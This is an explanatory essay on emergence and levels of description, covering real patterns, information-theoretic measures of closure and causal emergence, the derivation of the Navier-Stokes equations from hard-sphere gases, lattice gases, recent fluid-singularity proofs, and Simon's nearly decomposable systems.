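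James Ladyman and Don Ross went further in a 2007 book, treating everything that exists, including particles, as a real pattern. Wallace uses patterns to relate one level to the level below it, whereas Ladyman and Ross use them to relate the objects at any level to the data about them, and they don't assume a lowest level exists. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, defines a real pattern as something indispensable to generalisations that can predict new cases. He warns that grids of cells are a misleading model because they have a fixed bottom level and their moving shapes appear in only one kind of data. Scientists usually want several kinds. For example, tectonic plates were first used to explain large-scale geology and fossils, and geologists eventually accepted them because of magnetic measurements of the ocean floor.

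"Indispensable" has proved difficult to define precisely. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez test Ladyman and Ross's definition on a data set D that contains two copies of a random 600-megabyte string. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern, because they occur twice. If 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits are added to them, the padded string still helps someone reconstruct D and is shorter than any complete description of D. It therefore passes the definition, even though half of it is irrelevant to D.

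Suñé and Martínez propose that a pattern Q is dispensable if there is a shorter pattern P for which

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P),

where K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces D when given P. In other words, anyone who has P learns nothing more about D from Q. This rule excludes the padded string. But someone could still make any random string count as real by inventing a data set with two copies of it, so Suñé and Martínez add that the data must come from the world.

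### Five ways for a level to emerge

Carroll and Parola build on Dennett to classify emergence into types. All but the last type satisfy the commuting condition, and these types differ in how the parts of the two levels are related.

| Type | Relation between the levels | Example | Conflict with known physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featureless (type 0) | The lower level need not divide into parts | Classical mechanics from a quantum wave function | No |
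| Local and direct (type 1a) | Higher-level parts consist of particular lower-level parts, and a short formula connects them | Density and pressure from molecules | No |
| Local and incompressible (type 1b) | As in type 1a, but the connection takes a list instead of a short formula | A glider, a shape that moves across a grid of cells | No |
| Nonlocal (type 2) | Higher-level variables depend on scattered lower-level parts | The jerk felt by a passenger in a car | Only if the parts also obey a new nonlocal law |
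| Augmented (type 3) | Some higher-level variables don't depend on the lower level at all | Consciousness as an extra variable that affects particles | Yes |

Carroll and Parola use the word "featureless" because a quantum wave function generally can't be split into a separate piece for each particle. They distinguish the direct type from the incompressible type by the length of the shortest program that turns microstates into higher-level states. The glider is an awkward example, because the complete list contains only 16 arrangements of five live cells. Carroll and Parola accept that the distinction is a matter of degree.

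Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. A passenger's jerk depends on the driver, the car and the road as well as on the passenger's own body, but it involves no new physics. Carroll and Parola also describe a more radical nonlocal case, in which the law for each particle has an extra term. That term is zero when a few particles collide in a laboratory but not when atoms are arranged as a brain. The term depends only on the particles, so the higher level still supervenes on the lower one. In augmented emergence, the extra term also depends on new variables that the particles don't determine.

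Both kinds of extra term contradict what physicists expect from quantum field theory, which should apply to the electrons in a brain as it does to any others. A theory with such terms would also have to respect conservation laws and avoid runaway instabilities. Carroll and Parola think augmented emergence might be more natural when the parts are complicated, such as cells or people.

### Measuring closure

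Carroll and Parola leave open when such patterns exist and how to measure them. One approach uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be the microstate and Z the group it belongs to. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025), a coarse-graining is emergent if

I(past of X; future of Z) − I(past of Z; future of Z) = 0

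for any number of future steps. The difference can't be negative, because anyone who knows the microstates also knows the groups. If it is zero, the microscopic past adds nothing to a prediction of the macroscopic future.

In the four-state system, for example, 1 goes to 3, 2 goes to 4, and both 3 and 4 go to 1. Suppose it starts in each state with equal probability. With the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, the current microstate and the current group each provide one bit about the next group, so the difference is zero. With the groups {1,3} and {2,4}, the microstate provides 0.81 bits and the group provides only 0.31. This half-bit difference measures how far the second grouping is from having a law of its own.

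Rosas and colleagues (2024) compare causally closed levels to software, because a programmer can understand and change a program without considering the hardware that runs it. They ask when it is useful to describe natural systems in the same way.

### Levels from symmetry

Rosas's 2025 paper gives one reason why closed levels exist. Suppose an operation g rearranges the microstates without changing the probabilities of the transitions between them:

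p(gx′ | gx) = p(x′ | x)

for every present state x and next state x′. Rosas proves that if a set of such operations forms a group in the mathematical sense, then lumping together all the states that they turn into one another produces a closed description.

An example is a model of diffusion devised by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. A hundred numbered particles are in two boxes, and at each step a randomly chosen particle moves to the other box. Renumbering the particles doesn't affect the probabilities, so an observer can ignore the numbers and record only how many particles are on the left. This reduces about 1.3 × 10³⁰ arrangements to 101. If 60 particles are on the left, the next step leaves 59 there with probability 0.6 and 61 with probability 0.4, whichever 60 they are. Swapping the boxes is also a symmetry, so an observer who ignores which box is which as well needs only 51 states, which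 record how unevenly the particles are divided. Larger sets of symmetries therefore give coarser levels, and the levels form a hierarchy.

Rosas also tested the idea on simulated Hopfield networks, simple models of memory whose neurons settle into stored patterns. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. For groupings based on these symmetries, such as one that records the letter but not its orientation, the current state predicted the state 250 steps later much better than it did for random groupings of the same size.

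Symmetry of this kind is sufficient for a closed level but not necessary. Any rearrangement that moves a state in the four-state system changes the system's transitions, yet {1,2} and {3,4} have a perfect law. A broader version of Rosas's theorem covers such cases, but its condition, which averages the transitions over the group, is equivalent to closure and so doesn't explain it. Symmetry also removes only some of the detail that a fluid description leaves out. Exchanging identical molecules makes no difference to a gas, but a description that ignores which molecule is which still includes every position and velocity.

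### Can a higher level do better than the lower one?

A closed level predicts its own future as well as the microstates do. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that a higher level can have more causal power than the level below it. They called this causal emergence and measured it using effective information. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's initial state and its next state, calculated as if an experimenter had put the system into each possible initial state equally often.

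Consider four states, of which A, B and C mix evenly, so that each leads to A, B or C with probability 1/3, while D always stays at D. If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Someone who knows the chosen state still has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty three quarters of the time and none otherwise. The effective information is therefore

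2 − (3/4) × log₂ 3 = 0.81 bits.

Grouping A, B and C gives two groups, each of which always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses each group half the time, the next group has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and knowing the chosen group removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so grouping the states seems to have added 0.19 bits of causal power.

The main objection is that the experimenter changed the experiment. Choosing each group half the time means choosing D half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The two levels tie if the experimenter uses the same probabilities for both.

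| Probabilities of choosing A, B, C, D | Information at the lower level | Information between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The claimed gain comes from comparing the lower level in the top row with the groups in the bottom row. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that, in general, grouping causes and effects can never increase the mutual information between them. Any gain in effective information must therefore come from a change in how often the experimenter chooses each microstate, and nothing in the system requires those choices to be uniform.

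Hoel argued in 2017 that a higher-level description resembles a code that lets a noisy channel carry more information than a badly chosen set of signals would. The comparison is good, but it weakens the original claim, because the most information anyone can send through the four-state system is 1 bit, and the lower level already allows this. Grouping states helps someone find the best signals but doesn't increase how much information the system can carry.

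Effective information can also fall when a grouping is good. In the earlier four-state system, where the groups {1,2} and {3,4} swap at every step, effective information is 1.5 bits for the microstates and 1 bit for the groups. The groups have a perfect law, but the measure shows no causal emergence because two groups can never score more than 1 bit. Liu and Zhang also report the criticism that the original theory picks the grouping with the most effective information without checking how accurately the resulting law describes the system. Later versions also require higher-level states to predict the microstates to a chosen accuracy.

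### Wholes and parts

Another measure, also called causal emergence, compares a whole with its parts taken separately. It subtracts the information each part provides about a higher-level variable's future from the information the variable itself provides about that future. Suppose two coins land at random on each toss, except that the number of heads is always even or always odd. Neither coin alone predicts whether the next number of heads will be even or odd, but the pair predicts it perfectly, so the measure equals 1 bit.

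Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* that this subtraction counts shared information repeatedly. If ten birds always fly in the same one of two directions, each bird provides the same bit about the flock's future, so the measure is 1 − 10 = −9. In a large system, such repetition can hide real emergence. Their first correction adds back the nine repeated bits, which gives zero here. That is the right result because any one bird is enough to predict the flock. With their corrected measures, Sas and colleagues detected emergence in both simulated and real flocks.

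Such measures don't show that the whole predicts better than a complete description of its parts. For example, someone who knows how both coins landed also knows whether the number of heads is even.

### A perfect law that predicts nothing

The pattern view needs more than closure, because a single group containing every microstate is closed, since both terms in the closure equation are zero. A description that groups nothing is also closed, because X and Z are then the same.

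Effective information excludes the single group, which scores zero bits, but has the problems already described. *Incoherent?* (2025), a paper on how multiple worlds could emerge from quantum mechanics, uses a condition called screening off. The higher-level variable must make a difference to what happens, and once we know its value, the lower-level details must make no further difference. A single group fails because something that never varies can't make a difference. This excludes the extreme case simply and convincingly, but a description with two groups still passes if one of them makes even a small difference to an outcome and the details add nothing, however little anyone cares about that outcome.

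Liu and Zhang's November 2026 paper gives a general definition of emergence using category theory, the mathematics of objects and the transformations between them. A coarse-graining counts as emergence if it is admissible, isn't merely a relabelling, and improves some chosen attribute of the description. Lumping everything into a single group isn't a relabelling, because it destroys information. Scientists therefore have to exclude it with their rules for which coarse-grainings are admissible, such as a minimum accuracy or number of groups. Liu and Zhang concede that their framework can't supply such rules for every case.

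The choice of attribute matters as well. In one of their examples, merging the 450 nodes of a network into nine communities raises its global efficiency from 0.29 to 0.88. Global efficiency is higher when paths between nodes are shorter. In another network, whose communities form a ring, the same reduction lowers it from 0.57 to 0.52. The increase in the first network doesn't show that it communicates better, because merging a community removes all the paths inside it.

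Predictive efficiency is closer to Dennett's idea. It is the information a description provides about the future divided by the information needed to specify its present state. In the example where A, B and C mix and D stays fixed, suppose all four states are equally likely. Specifying the exact state takes 2 bits, but only 0.81 bits help predict the future. Specifying the group takes 0.81 bits, all of which help. Grouping therefore raises the efficiency from 0.41 to 1 without changing the probabilities or losing any predictions. If all four states are put in a single group, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so Liu and Zhang's definition excludes that case.

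This gain is more convincing than the one in effective information, but few systems allow it unless some predictions are given up. In a classical gas, different microstates almost always lead to different detailed futures, so a description that kept every prediction about the molecules could merge hardly any states. An engineer gets a small theory by giving up those predictions and keeping the ones about pressure and temperature. The engineer chooses what to predict, though whether the small theory works still depends on the gas. Liu and Zhang recommend choosing the attribute and the constraints before looking for a favourable grouping, since otherwise researchers may only be showing that their preferred description scores well on their preferred measure.

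## What a derivation from molecules adds to the equations of fluids

Fluid mechanics is a good test of whether prediction needs a derivation from lower-level physics, because engineers used its equations long before anyone could derive them from a correct theory of molecules. Claude-Louis Navier published the equations for a viscous fluid in 1822. He started from molecules, but he pictured friction as a force between pairs of molecules that depends on how fast they approach or separate. In a gas, friction actually comes from molecules carrying momentum between faster and slower layers. In 1845, George Gabriel Stokes reached the same equations from assumptions about a continuous substance, without using molecules, and gave them their modern form. Some leading scientists doubted that atoms existed until Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908.

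### The equations without molecules

In modern terms, Stokes's argument follows the recipe for an effective field theory (EFT). Mass and momentum are conserved, so the momentum in a small volume of fluid changes only when fluid carries momentum across the boundary or something pushes on the volume. Neighbouring fluid pushes through pressure and friction, and symmetry limits what the friction can depend on. It can't depend on the velocity itself, because tea behaves the same in a smoothly moving train as it does at home. It can't depend on how fast the fluid rotates, because layers don't slide past one another in fluid that turns like a solid body. The friction can therefore depend only on the rate at which the flow deforms the fluid.

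If the fluid has no preferred direction and the flow varies slowly from place to place, friction is proportional to that rate, with one constant for shearing and another for compression. When the density ρ is constant, the second constant drops out, which leaves

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, f any external force such as gravity, and μ the viscosity. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small piece of fluid. The term with μ evens out differences in velocity, and the condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid enters any small volume as leaves it.

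Nothing in this argument gives μ a value, so engineers measure it. For smooth flow through a narrow tube of radius a and length L, the equations imply that a pressure difference Δp drives a volume πa⁴Δp/(8μL) through the tube every second. One measurement on water at 20 °C gives μ = 0.001 pascal-seconds. With no further constants to adjust, the equations then predict that a tube twice as wide will carry 16 times as much, and that a round sand grain 0.02 millimetres across will sink at about 0.36 millimetres per second.

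Very different fluids also behave alike. Two flows of the same shape match if they have the same Reynolds number, UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L is a typical size and ν = μ/ρ. Air's ν is about 15 times water's, so a model in a water tank behaves like an object about 15 times as large moving through air at the same speed.

The derivation leaves out terms that matter when the flow changes over short distances. In a gas, their relative size is roughly the mean free path (the average distance a molecule travels between collisions) divided by the size of the flow. In ordinary air the mean free path is about 70 nanometres, so for a pipe one centimetre wide the ratio is about seven millionths. At an altitude of 100 kilometres the mean free path is around ten centimetres, which is comparable to the size of a small satellite, so the equations fail for the flow around one.

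Conservation also explains why so few variables are enough to describe a fluid. Collisions erase most details of how molecules are moving in about a tenth of a nanosecond, but they conserve mass, momentum and energy, so a local excess of any of these can disappear only by moving elsewhere. Viscosity evens out differences in velocity over a distance L in roughly L²/ν, where ν is the kinematic viscosity. For a centimetre of air, this takes about seven seconds. On the pattern view, density, velocity and temperature are good variables because they outlast the other details by a wide margin.

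### What molecules explain about viscosity

The equations don't predict how viscosity changes from one fluid or temperature to another. Air and water obey the same equations between 0 and 100 °C, but heating them across that range makes air about a quarter more viscous and reduces water's viscosity to about a sixth.

In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell used molecules to predict that the viscosity of a gas doesn't depend on its density. If you double the density, twice as many molecules carry momentum between layers of the gas. But each travels only half as far before a collision, so it brings momentum from a layer whose velocity differs half as much, and the two effects cancel. Maxwell tested this with discs swinging in air and found the friction practically constant between atmospheric pressure and about a sixtieth of it.

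No such simple argument exists for water. Chemists can calculate its viscosity by simulating molecules, but the result depends heavily on the model of the molecule. González and Abascal found in 2010 that a popular simple model, TIP3P, gives little more than a third of the measured value at 25 °C, while a more carefully fitted one, TIP4P/2005, comes within about 5%. Water made of TIP3P molecules would still follow the Navier-Stokes equations, but with the wrong viscosity. An engineer would get a more accurate value from a viscometer than from either simulation.

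### From Newton's laws to fluid equations

In his 1900 list of problems, David Hilbert asked for mathematical foundations for physics, including a rigorous way to get "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua". In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) completed this derivation for a gas of hard spheres.

They start with N spheres of diameter ε in a box of width one. The spheres move in straight lines, bounce off one another without losing energy, and re-enter on the opposite side when they leave the box. Their starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent of one another. In the first step, N grows and ε shrinks while the collision rate α = Nε² stays fixed. Deng and colleagues prove that the density n of spheres at position x with velocity v then follows Boltzmann's equation,

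(∂/∂t + v·∇)n = αQ(n, n).

The left side describes spheres moving freely. The right side adds the spheres that collisions bring to velocity v and subtracts those that collisions remove from it. To calculate Q, Boltzmann assumed that two spheres about to collide are statistically independent. The proof is hard because spheres that have already collided, directly or through others, are no longer independent, and some of them will collide again.

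Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the spheres' independence lasts for at least a short time. Deriving the fluid equations requires it to last longer, for a time that grows with the number of collisions. *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026) explains how Yu Deng and colleagues extended the result to these longer times. Spheres in infinite space eventually spread out and stop colliding, but in a box they keep colliding, so Deng and colleagues had to analyse huge numbers of collision patterns and show that repeated encounters have a negligible effect on the statistics. Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026, partly for this work.

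The second step, which relies mostly on earlier results, lets the collision rate α grow without limit. Frequent collisions give the velocities at each point a bell-shaped distribution. The local density, average velocity and temperature completely describe this distribution, and they obey fluid equations. Close to equilibrium, these are the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations with an added equation for heat. In another limit, they are the compressible Euler equations, which have no viscosity.

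The derivation also explains why friction has a direction in time, which Stokes had to assume. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, yet friction makes a swirl in a cup die away and never makes one start. If every molecule's velocity were reversed just after a swirl in a box of gas had died away, the gas would still look at rest to a fluid engineer, but the molecules would retrace their paths and the swirl would come back. The commuting condition therefore fails for fluids if it has to hold for every microstate. The theorem requires it only for nearly all the states that a random, independent start produces, and such a start almost never contains the correlations found in the reversed state. Friction's direction in time comes from this assumption about the start rather than from the laws of collision.

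### How much of this applies to air and water

The spheres fill a fraction of the box proportional to Nε³ = αε, which goes to zero in the first step, so the theorem applies to a gas so thin that its molecules take up a negligible share of its volume. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, argues that the problem therefore remains open. In a dense fluid, molecules collide repeatedly with the same neighbours, so they are no longer statistically independent and Boltzmann's equation fails. Gao suggests a possible starting point in the Enskog equation, which corrects Boltzmann's for the space that molecules occupy.

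Gao is right about water. If its molecules were spheres 0.28 nanometres across, they would fill nearly 40% of its volume, and they also attract one another strongly, which hard spheres don't. But molecules fill less than a thousandth of the air around a wing, and engineers treat that air as a fluid. This counts against Gao's further claims that real fluids must be dense and that the derived equations describe only a "rescaled gas". The charge of circularity is also weak, because Deng and colleagues shrink the spheres before they raise the collision rate, so the gas stays thin throughout.

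A more awkward problem is that the proof's error estimate requires α to be much smaller than √(log|log ε|), which grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks. For a cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C, with molecules treated as spheres 0.37 nanometres across, α is about 37,000 and the square root is about 1.7. To meet the condition at that collision rate, the spheres would need a diameter of less than exp(−exp(10⁹)) of the width of the box. The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary. Experiments leave no doubt that air follows the equations, but nobody can yet use the theorem to prove that an actual box of air does. Physicists could calculate how close a finite system comes to the infinite one for phase transitions, but for fluids they know this mainly from measurements.

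Mathematicians have also tried to derive the equations of fluids directly from particles, without Boltzmann's equation. This would be the natural way to include liquids. According to Kenig, progress has so far needed extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces on the particles. So the best explanation of the equations for water is still close to Stokes's: water molecules conserve mass, momentum and energy, the liquid has no preferred direction, and its flows change little over molecular distances.

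### Fictitious particles on a grid

In the 1980s physicists found a way to test that explanation with lattice gases, whose particles resemble no real molecule. A lattice gas consists of identical particles that hop between the points of a grid at the same speed, with at most one particle moving in each direction at each point. When particles meet, a simple rule redirects them without changing their number or total momentum.

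In the 1970s, Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau studied particles moving on a square grid, where two particles that meet head-on leave at right angles to their original paths. At large scales, the particles do not flow like a real fluid. In 1986, Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau used a grid on which each point has six neighbours, and averages over many particles followed the two-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations.

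The reason is that pressure depends on products of two direction components, summed over the allowed directions of motion, while viscosity and the transport of momentum by the flow depend on sums of products of four. For a line at an angle φ to one of the grid's axes, the simplest such sums add up the cos² or cos⁴ of the angles between the line and each allowed direction.

| Grid | Sum of cos², any φ | Sum of cos⁴, φ = 0° | Sum of cos⁴, φ = 45° |
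|---|---|---|---|
| Square (4 directions) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hexagonal (6 directions) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

On the square grid, pressure is the same in every direction but the other stresses aren't, so a flow along the grid lines behaves differently from a diagonal one. Averaging never removes this difference. On the hexagonal grid, the last two columns agree, as they would for any other angle.

The square grid also conserves quantities that water does not. Two particles that meet head-on have no total momentum, so when they leave a row, the momentum along that row stays the same. Each row therefore keeps its own momentum forever. The hexagonal grid conserves one quantity it shouldn't if particles collide only in pairs, but Frisch and colleagues fixed this by adding collisions among three particles.

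The grid also gives the particles a preferred state of rest, which a real fluid does not have. This multiplies the term u·∇u by a factor that depends on the density and is 0.375 when a fifth of the places are occupied. The defect is harmless at constant density, because the factor is then constant and a researcher can remove it by changing the unit of time. Three dimensions were harder because no regular three-dimensional grid has enough symmetry. D'Humières, Lallemand and Frisch solved this problem by using a four-dimensional grid one cell thick in the extra direction.

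So the molecules' attraction to one another, their shape, and even differences in their speeds affect the equations only through the value of the viscosity. What the molecules conserve and the symmetry of their motion matter a great deal. This supports the pluralists' view that most of the lower level is irrelevant to the equations. But physicists found out which grids would fail by deriving the fluid's equations from the rules for individual particles, though the fluid was fictitious.

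### Putting the noise back

Viscosity makes it hard to build an EFT of a fluid by the usual method. That method starts from a Lagrangian, and an ordinary Lagrangian conserves the energy of the variables it contains. In a viscous fluid, the flow loses energy to the motion of molecules, which the theory leaves out.

In *Effective field theory of dissipative fluids* (2015), Michael Crossley, Paolo Glorioso and Hong Liu give every variable two copies, one evolving forwards in time and the other backwards, as physicists already did for quantum systems at a finite temperature. The average of the copies describes the flow, and their difference describes random fluctuations around it. They then write down every term that the symmetries allow, while requiring that probabilities add up to one and that a fluid left alone can settle into thermal equilibrium. The leading terms give the Navier-Stokes equations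 when fluctuations are small, and friction can only increase entropy.

The theory also fixes the size of the fluctuations. Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz had added them to the fluid equations by hand in 1957. In a fluid at temperature T, the random part of the shear stress, averaged over a volume V and a time t, has a variance of

2kTμ/(Vt),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The same μ sets both the friction and the noise, so an engineer who has measured one can predict the other. In a cubic centimetre of water over one second, the random stress is about three billionths of a pascal. That is three millionths of the friction in water sheared gently at a rate of one per second. In a cubic micrometre over a millisecond, it is about 90 times as large as that friction.

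Noise also limits how much we can improve the equations by adding the next terms in the expansion, which contain more derivatives of the velocity. In 1970 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright reported that, in simulated hard spheres, the correlation between a particle's current and earlier velocities fades much more slowly than the standard theory of collisions implied. The particle stirs up a small vortex, which keeps pushing it along. In three dimensions, such effects change the viscosity by an amount that shrinks only as the square root of the flow's frequency, while the next terms in the expansion shrink in proportion to the frequency. For slow enough flows, the noise is therefore the larger correction.

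Crossley and colleagues derived their constraints from quantum mechanics and thermal equilibrium. They used general facts about any lower-level theory that could underlie a fluid, but didn't need a model of the molecules. Their work is hard to assign to either side of the dispute because it relies a good deal on the lower level but uses almost none of its detail.

### A flow that leaves the domain of validity

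Solutions of the equations can also reach conditions where the equations no longer describe the fluid. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, proves that this can happen even when the fluid starts from rest. In the proof, which OpenAI's AI system found, a smooth force acts on a limited region of an incompressible fluid with any positive viscosity. The fluid's speed grows without bound within a finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. This settles one of the official versions of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000.

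The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and flows out along its axis. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the core's radius shrinks as τ^(1/2) and its length as τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h). When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times thinner and slightly more than ten times as fast. Its energy still falls because it contains much less fluid. On its own, this flow would need an infinite force at the edge of the core. The proof adds small ripples that grow by drawing energy from the vortex and carry momentum to where it is missing, so the external force can stay smooth.

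A real fluid could not follow this solution to the end. Ignoring h and factors of order one, the vortex has a speed of about ν divided by its radius. In water, that is one metre per second at a radius of a micrometre and a kilometre per second at a nanometre. At a nanometre, it is no longer reasonable to treat the water as incompressible, because the speed is close to that of sound in water (about 1.5 kilometres per second), or as continuous, because the radius is only about three molecules wide. In air, both assumptions fail at a radius of several tens of nanometres, close to the mean free path.

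OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) suggests that anyone who wanted to follow a fluid past a singularity would have to track each particle. One could first try less drastic changes, switching to equations for a compressible fluid and then, in a gas, to Boltzmann's equation. But some change of theory is unavoidable. Deng and colleagues' derivation of the Navier–Stokes equations covers flows near equilibrium and relies on smooth solutions, so it doesn't apply past a singularity either.

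Physicists had to build accelerators to get anywhere near the energy at which Fermi's theory breaks down. The fluid starts gently and is driven by a smooth force, yet its own motion carries it to conditions where the fluid equations break down. Users of an effective theory therefore sometimes have to keep checking that it still applies as the system evolves.

Many mathematicians objected that the result depended too much on the force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported in September that three of them had proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a very contrived force. However, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, show that a uniformly small force is enough if the fluid is already moving at the start. Their self-contained argument also helps with a complaint from Hansen (2026), in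 *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that OpenAI's written proof doesn't correspond to the version a computer checked.

In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who used AI heavily, proved that the equations can produce a singularity with no external force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes how they computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao adds that the write-up still needs work. The computer-checked part takes the approximate solution as given, and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical data for that solution as of 21 November.

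None of this changes forecasts of flow through a pipe or around a wing. A singularity forms only in a very particular flow, and both proofs use equations that leave out thermal noise, which is large at the scales where the vortex would end.

### What each side can claim

Pluralists can point out that engineers have relied on these equations since the nineteenth century, that nobody has rigorously derived them for water, and that the 2025 theorem changed no prediction about air. A theory can therefore succeed before anyone derives it. A stronger pluralism, on which the laws of fluids don't depend on molecules at all, is much harder to defend. Fluids conserve momentum because colliding molecules do, and particles restricted to a square grid fail to reproduce the fluid equations because their motion lacks the right symmetry.

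Reductionists can therefore claim that the assumptions of Stokes's argument are facts about the lower level. But they have to accept that these facts are few and general, and that a person can discover them by watching water. They have the better case about everything the equations leave out, such as why thinner air is just as viscous, or how thin air can become before the equations fail.

The connection between the levels has also let physicists infer the properties of molecules from measurements of fluids. In 1865 Josef Loschmidt calculated the size of air molecules from their mean free path, which Maxwell's theory gave from measurements of viscosity, and an estimate of how much air would shrink if it became liquid. His result of about a nanometre across was roughly three times too large, but it was one of the first good estimates of the size of a molecule.

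## Why insensitivity to detail appears outside physics

A fluid can be described with only a few variables because colliding molecules conserve mass, momentum and energy. Companies and economies have no comparable conservation laws, yet people often predict them fairly well without knowing what each member is doing. Two general explanations don't rely on physics. One is that the parts of many systems form groups with only weak links between them. The other is that a change in one of a model's constants can be offset by changes in others, so its predictions depend on only a few combinations of them.

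### Weak links between groups

The economist Herbert Simon gave an example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A building has outer walls that let no heat through and well-insulated walls between its rooms. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, each with a thermometer. At first, temperatures vary throughout the building. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has almost the same temperature.

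A building with four rooms in two pairs makes the arithmetic easy. Rooms 1 and 2 exchange heat at a rate of 1 per hour, as do rooms 3 and 4. Between the pairs, room 1 exchanges heat with room 3, and room 2 with room 4, at a rate of only 0.01. The temperature of room 1 then obeys

dT₁/dt = (T₂ − T₁) + 0.01(T₃ − T₁),

and the other three rooms have similar equations. Both rooms in a pair move towards each other, so the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 2 per hour. The difference between the averages of the two pairs shrinks at 0.02 per hour. After three hours, e⁻⁶ or about 0.25% of the difference within each pair remains, compared with e^(−0.06) or about 94% of the difference between the pairs.

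| Time | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 °C | 20 °C | 16 °C | 12 °C |
| 3 hours | 21.77 °C | 21.76 °C | 14.24 °C | 14.23 °C |
| 300 hours | 18.01 °C | 18.01 °C | 17.99 °C | 17.99 °C |

From three hours on, the two averages are enough to predict all four temperatures to within a hundredth of a degree. After 300 hours, a single average is almost as good.

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, treated the general case, which they called a nearly decomposable system. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, it responds to the others only through their overall state.

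In the four-room building, the pair averages follow their own law exactly because the links between the pairs are symmetrical. If the only link between the pairs were instead a wall between rooms 2 and 3, with an exchange rate of 0.02, all the heat leaving the warmer pair would come from room 2, which is slightly cooler than the pair's average. The difference between the pairs would therefore shrink at 0.0198 per hour instead of 0.02, so a forecast using only the averages would get the rate wrong by about 1%. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how such errors depend on the strongest coupling between groups and on the strength of the coupling within each group.

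This argument applies beyond heat because it depends only on the pattern of strong and weak links. Simon found the same pattern in organisations, where people deal mostly with others in their own department. He also found it in chemistry, where breaking a covalent bond inside a molecule takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while breaking a hydrogen bond between molecules takes about 10. In an economy, the price of a product depends mainly on a few other products and on aggregates such as the general price level. But consumers buy from nearly every industry, so Simon had to make an exception for them.

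Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, although they are common in nature. He argued that they are common because complex systems evolve much faster when they can be built up from stable parts. He compared this to opening a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly takes 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500.

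This explains why organisms and institutions contain stable parts, but it is less clear that the links between those parts must be weak. A later commentary, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon only hoped these were less important. Researchers can check this in a particular system by measuring the links. A few strong links between groups would ruin the approximation.

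### Constants that compensate for one another

Weak links also make some of a system's constants unimportant. In the four-room building, doubling the exchange rate within the pairs changes the temperatures at three hours by only 0.005 °C, while doubling the much smaller rate between the pairs changes them by 0.2 °C. Many models without separate groups are also much more sensitive to some constants than to others.

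Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, which decay at rates θ₁ and θ₂. A detector measures only the total amount left,

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t).

Suppose the true decay rates are 1 and 1.2 per hour, and the detector takes readings after one, two and three hours. Raising both rates by 0.1 changes the first reading by 0.064. Setting both rates to 1.1 changes no reading by more than 0.005, because the faster decay of one substance nearly cancels out the slower decay of the other.

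The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity for any model that assigns probabilities to data. If P(x|θ) is the probability of the data x when the constants have the values θ, the entries of the matrix are

gᵢⱼ = −⟨∂² log P(x|θ) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over the data the model would produce. When the readings yₖ have independent, normally distributed errors of size σ, this becomes

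gᵢⱼ = (1/σ²) Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂θⱼ).

Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of constants that the data constrain independently of the others. A small change of size δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shifts the predictions by δ√λ standard errors, so an experiment can determine that combination to within about 1/√λ. Researchers call combinations with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small eigenvalues sloppy.

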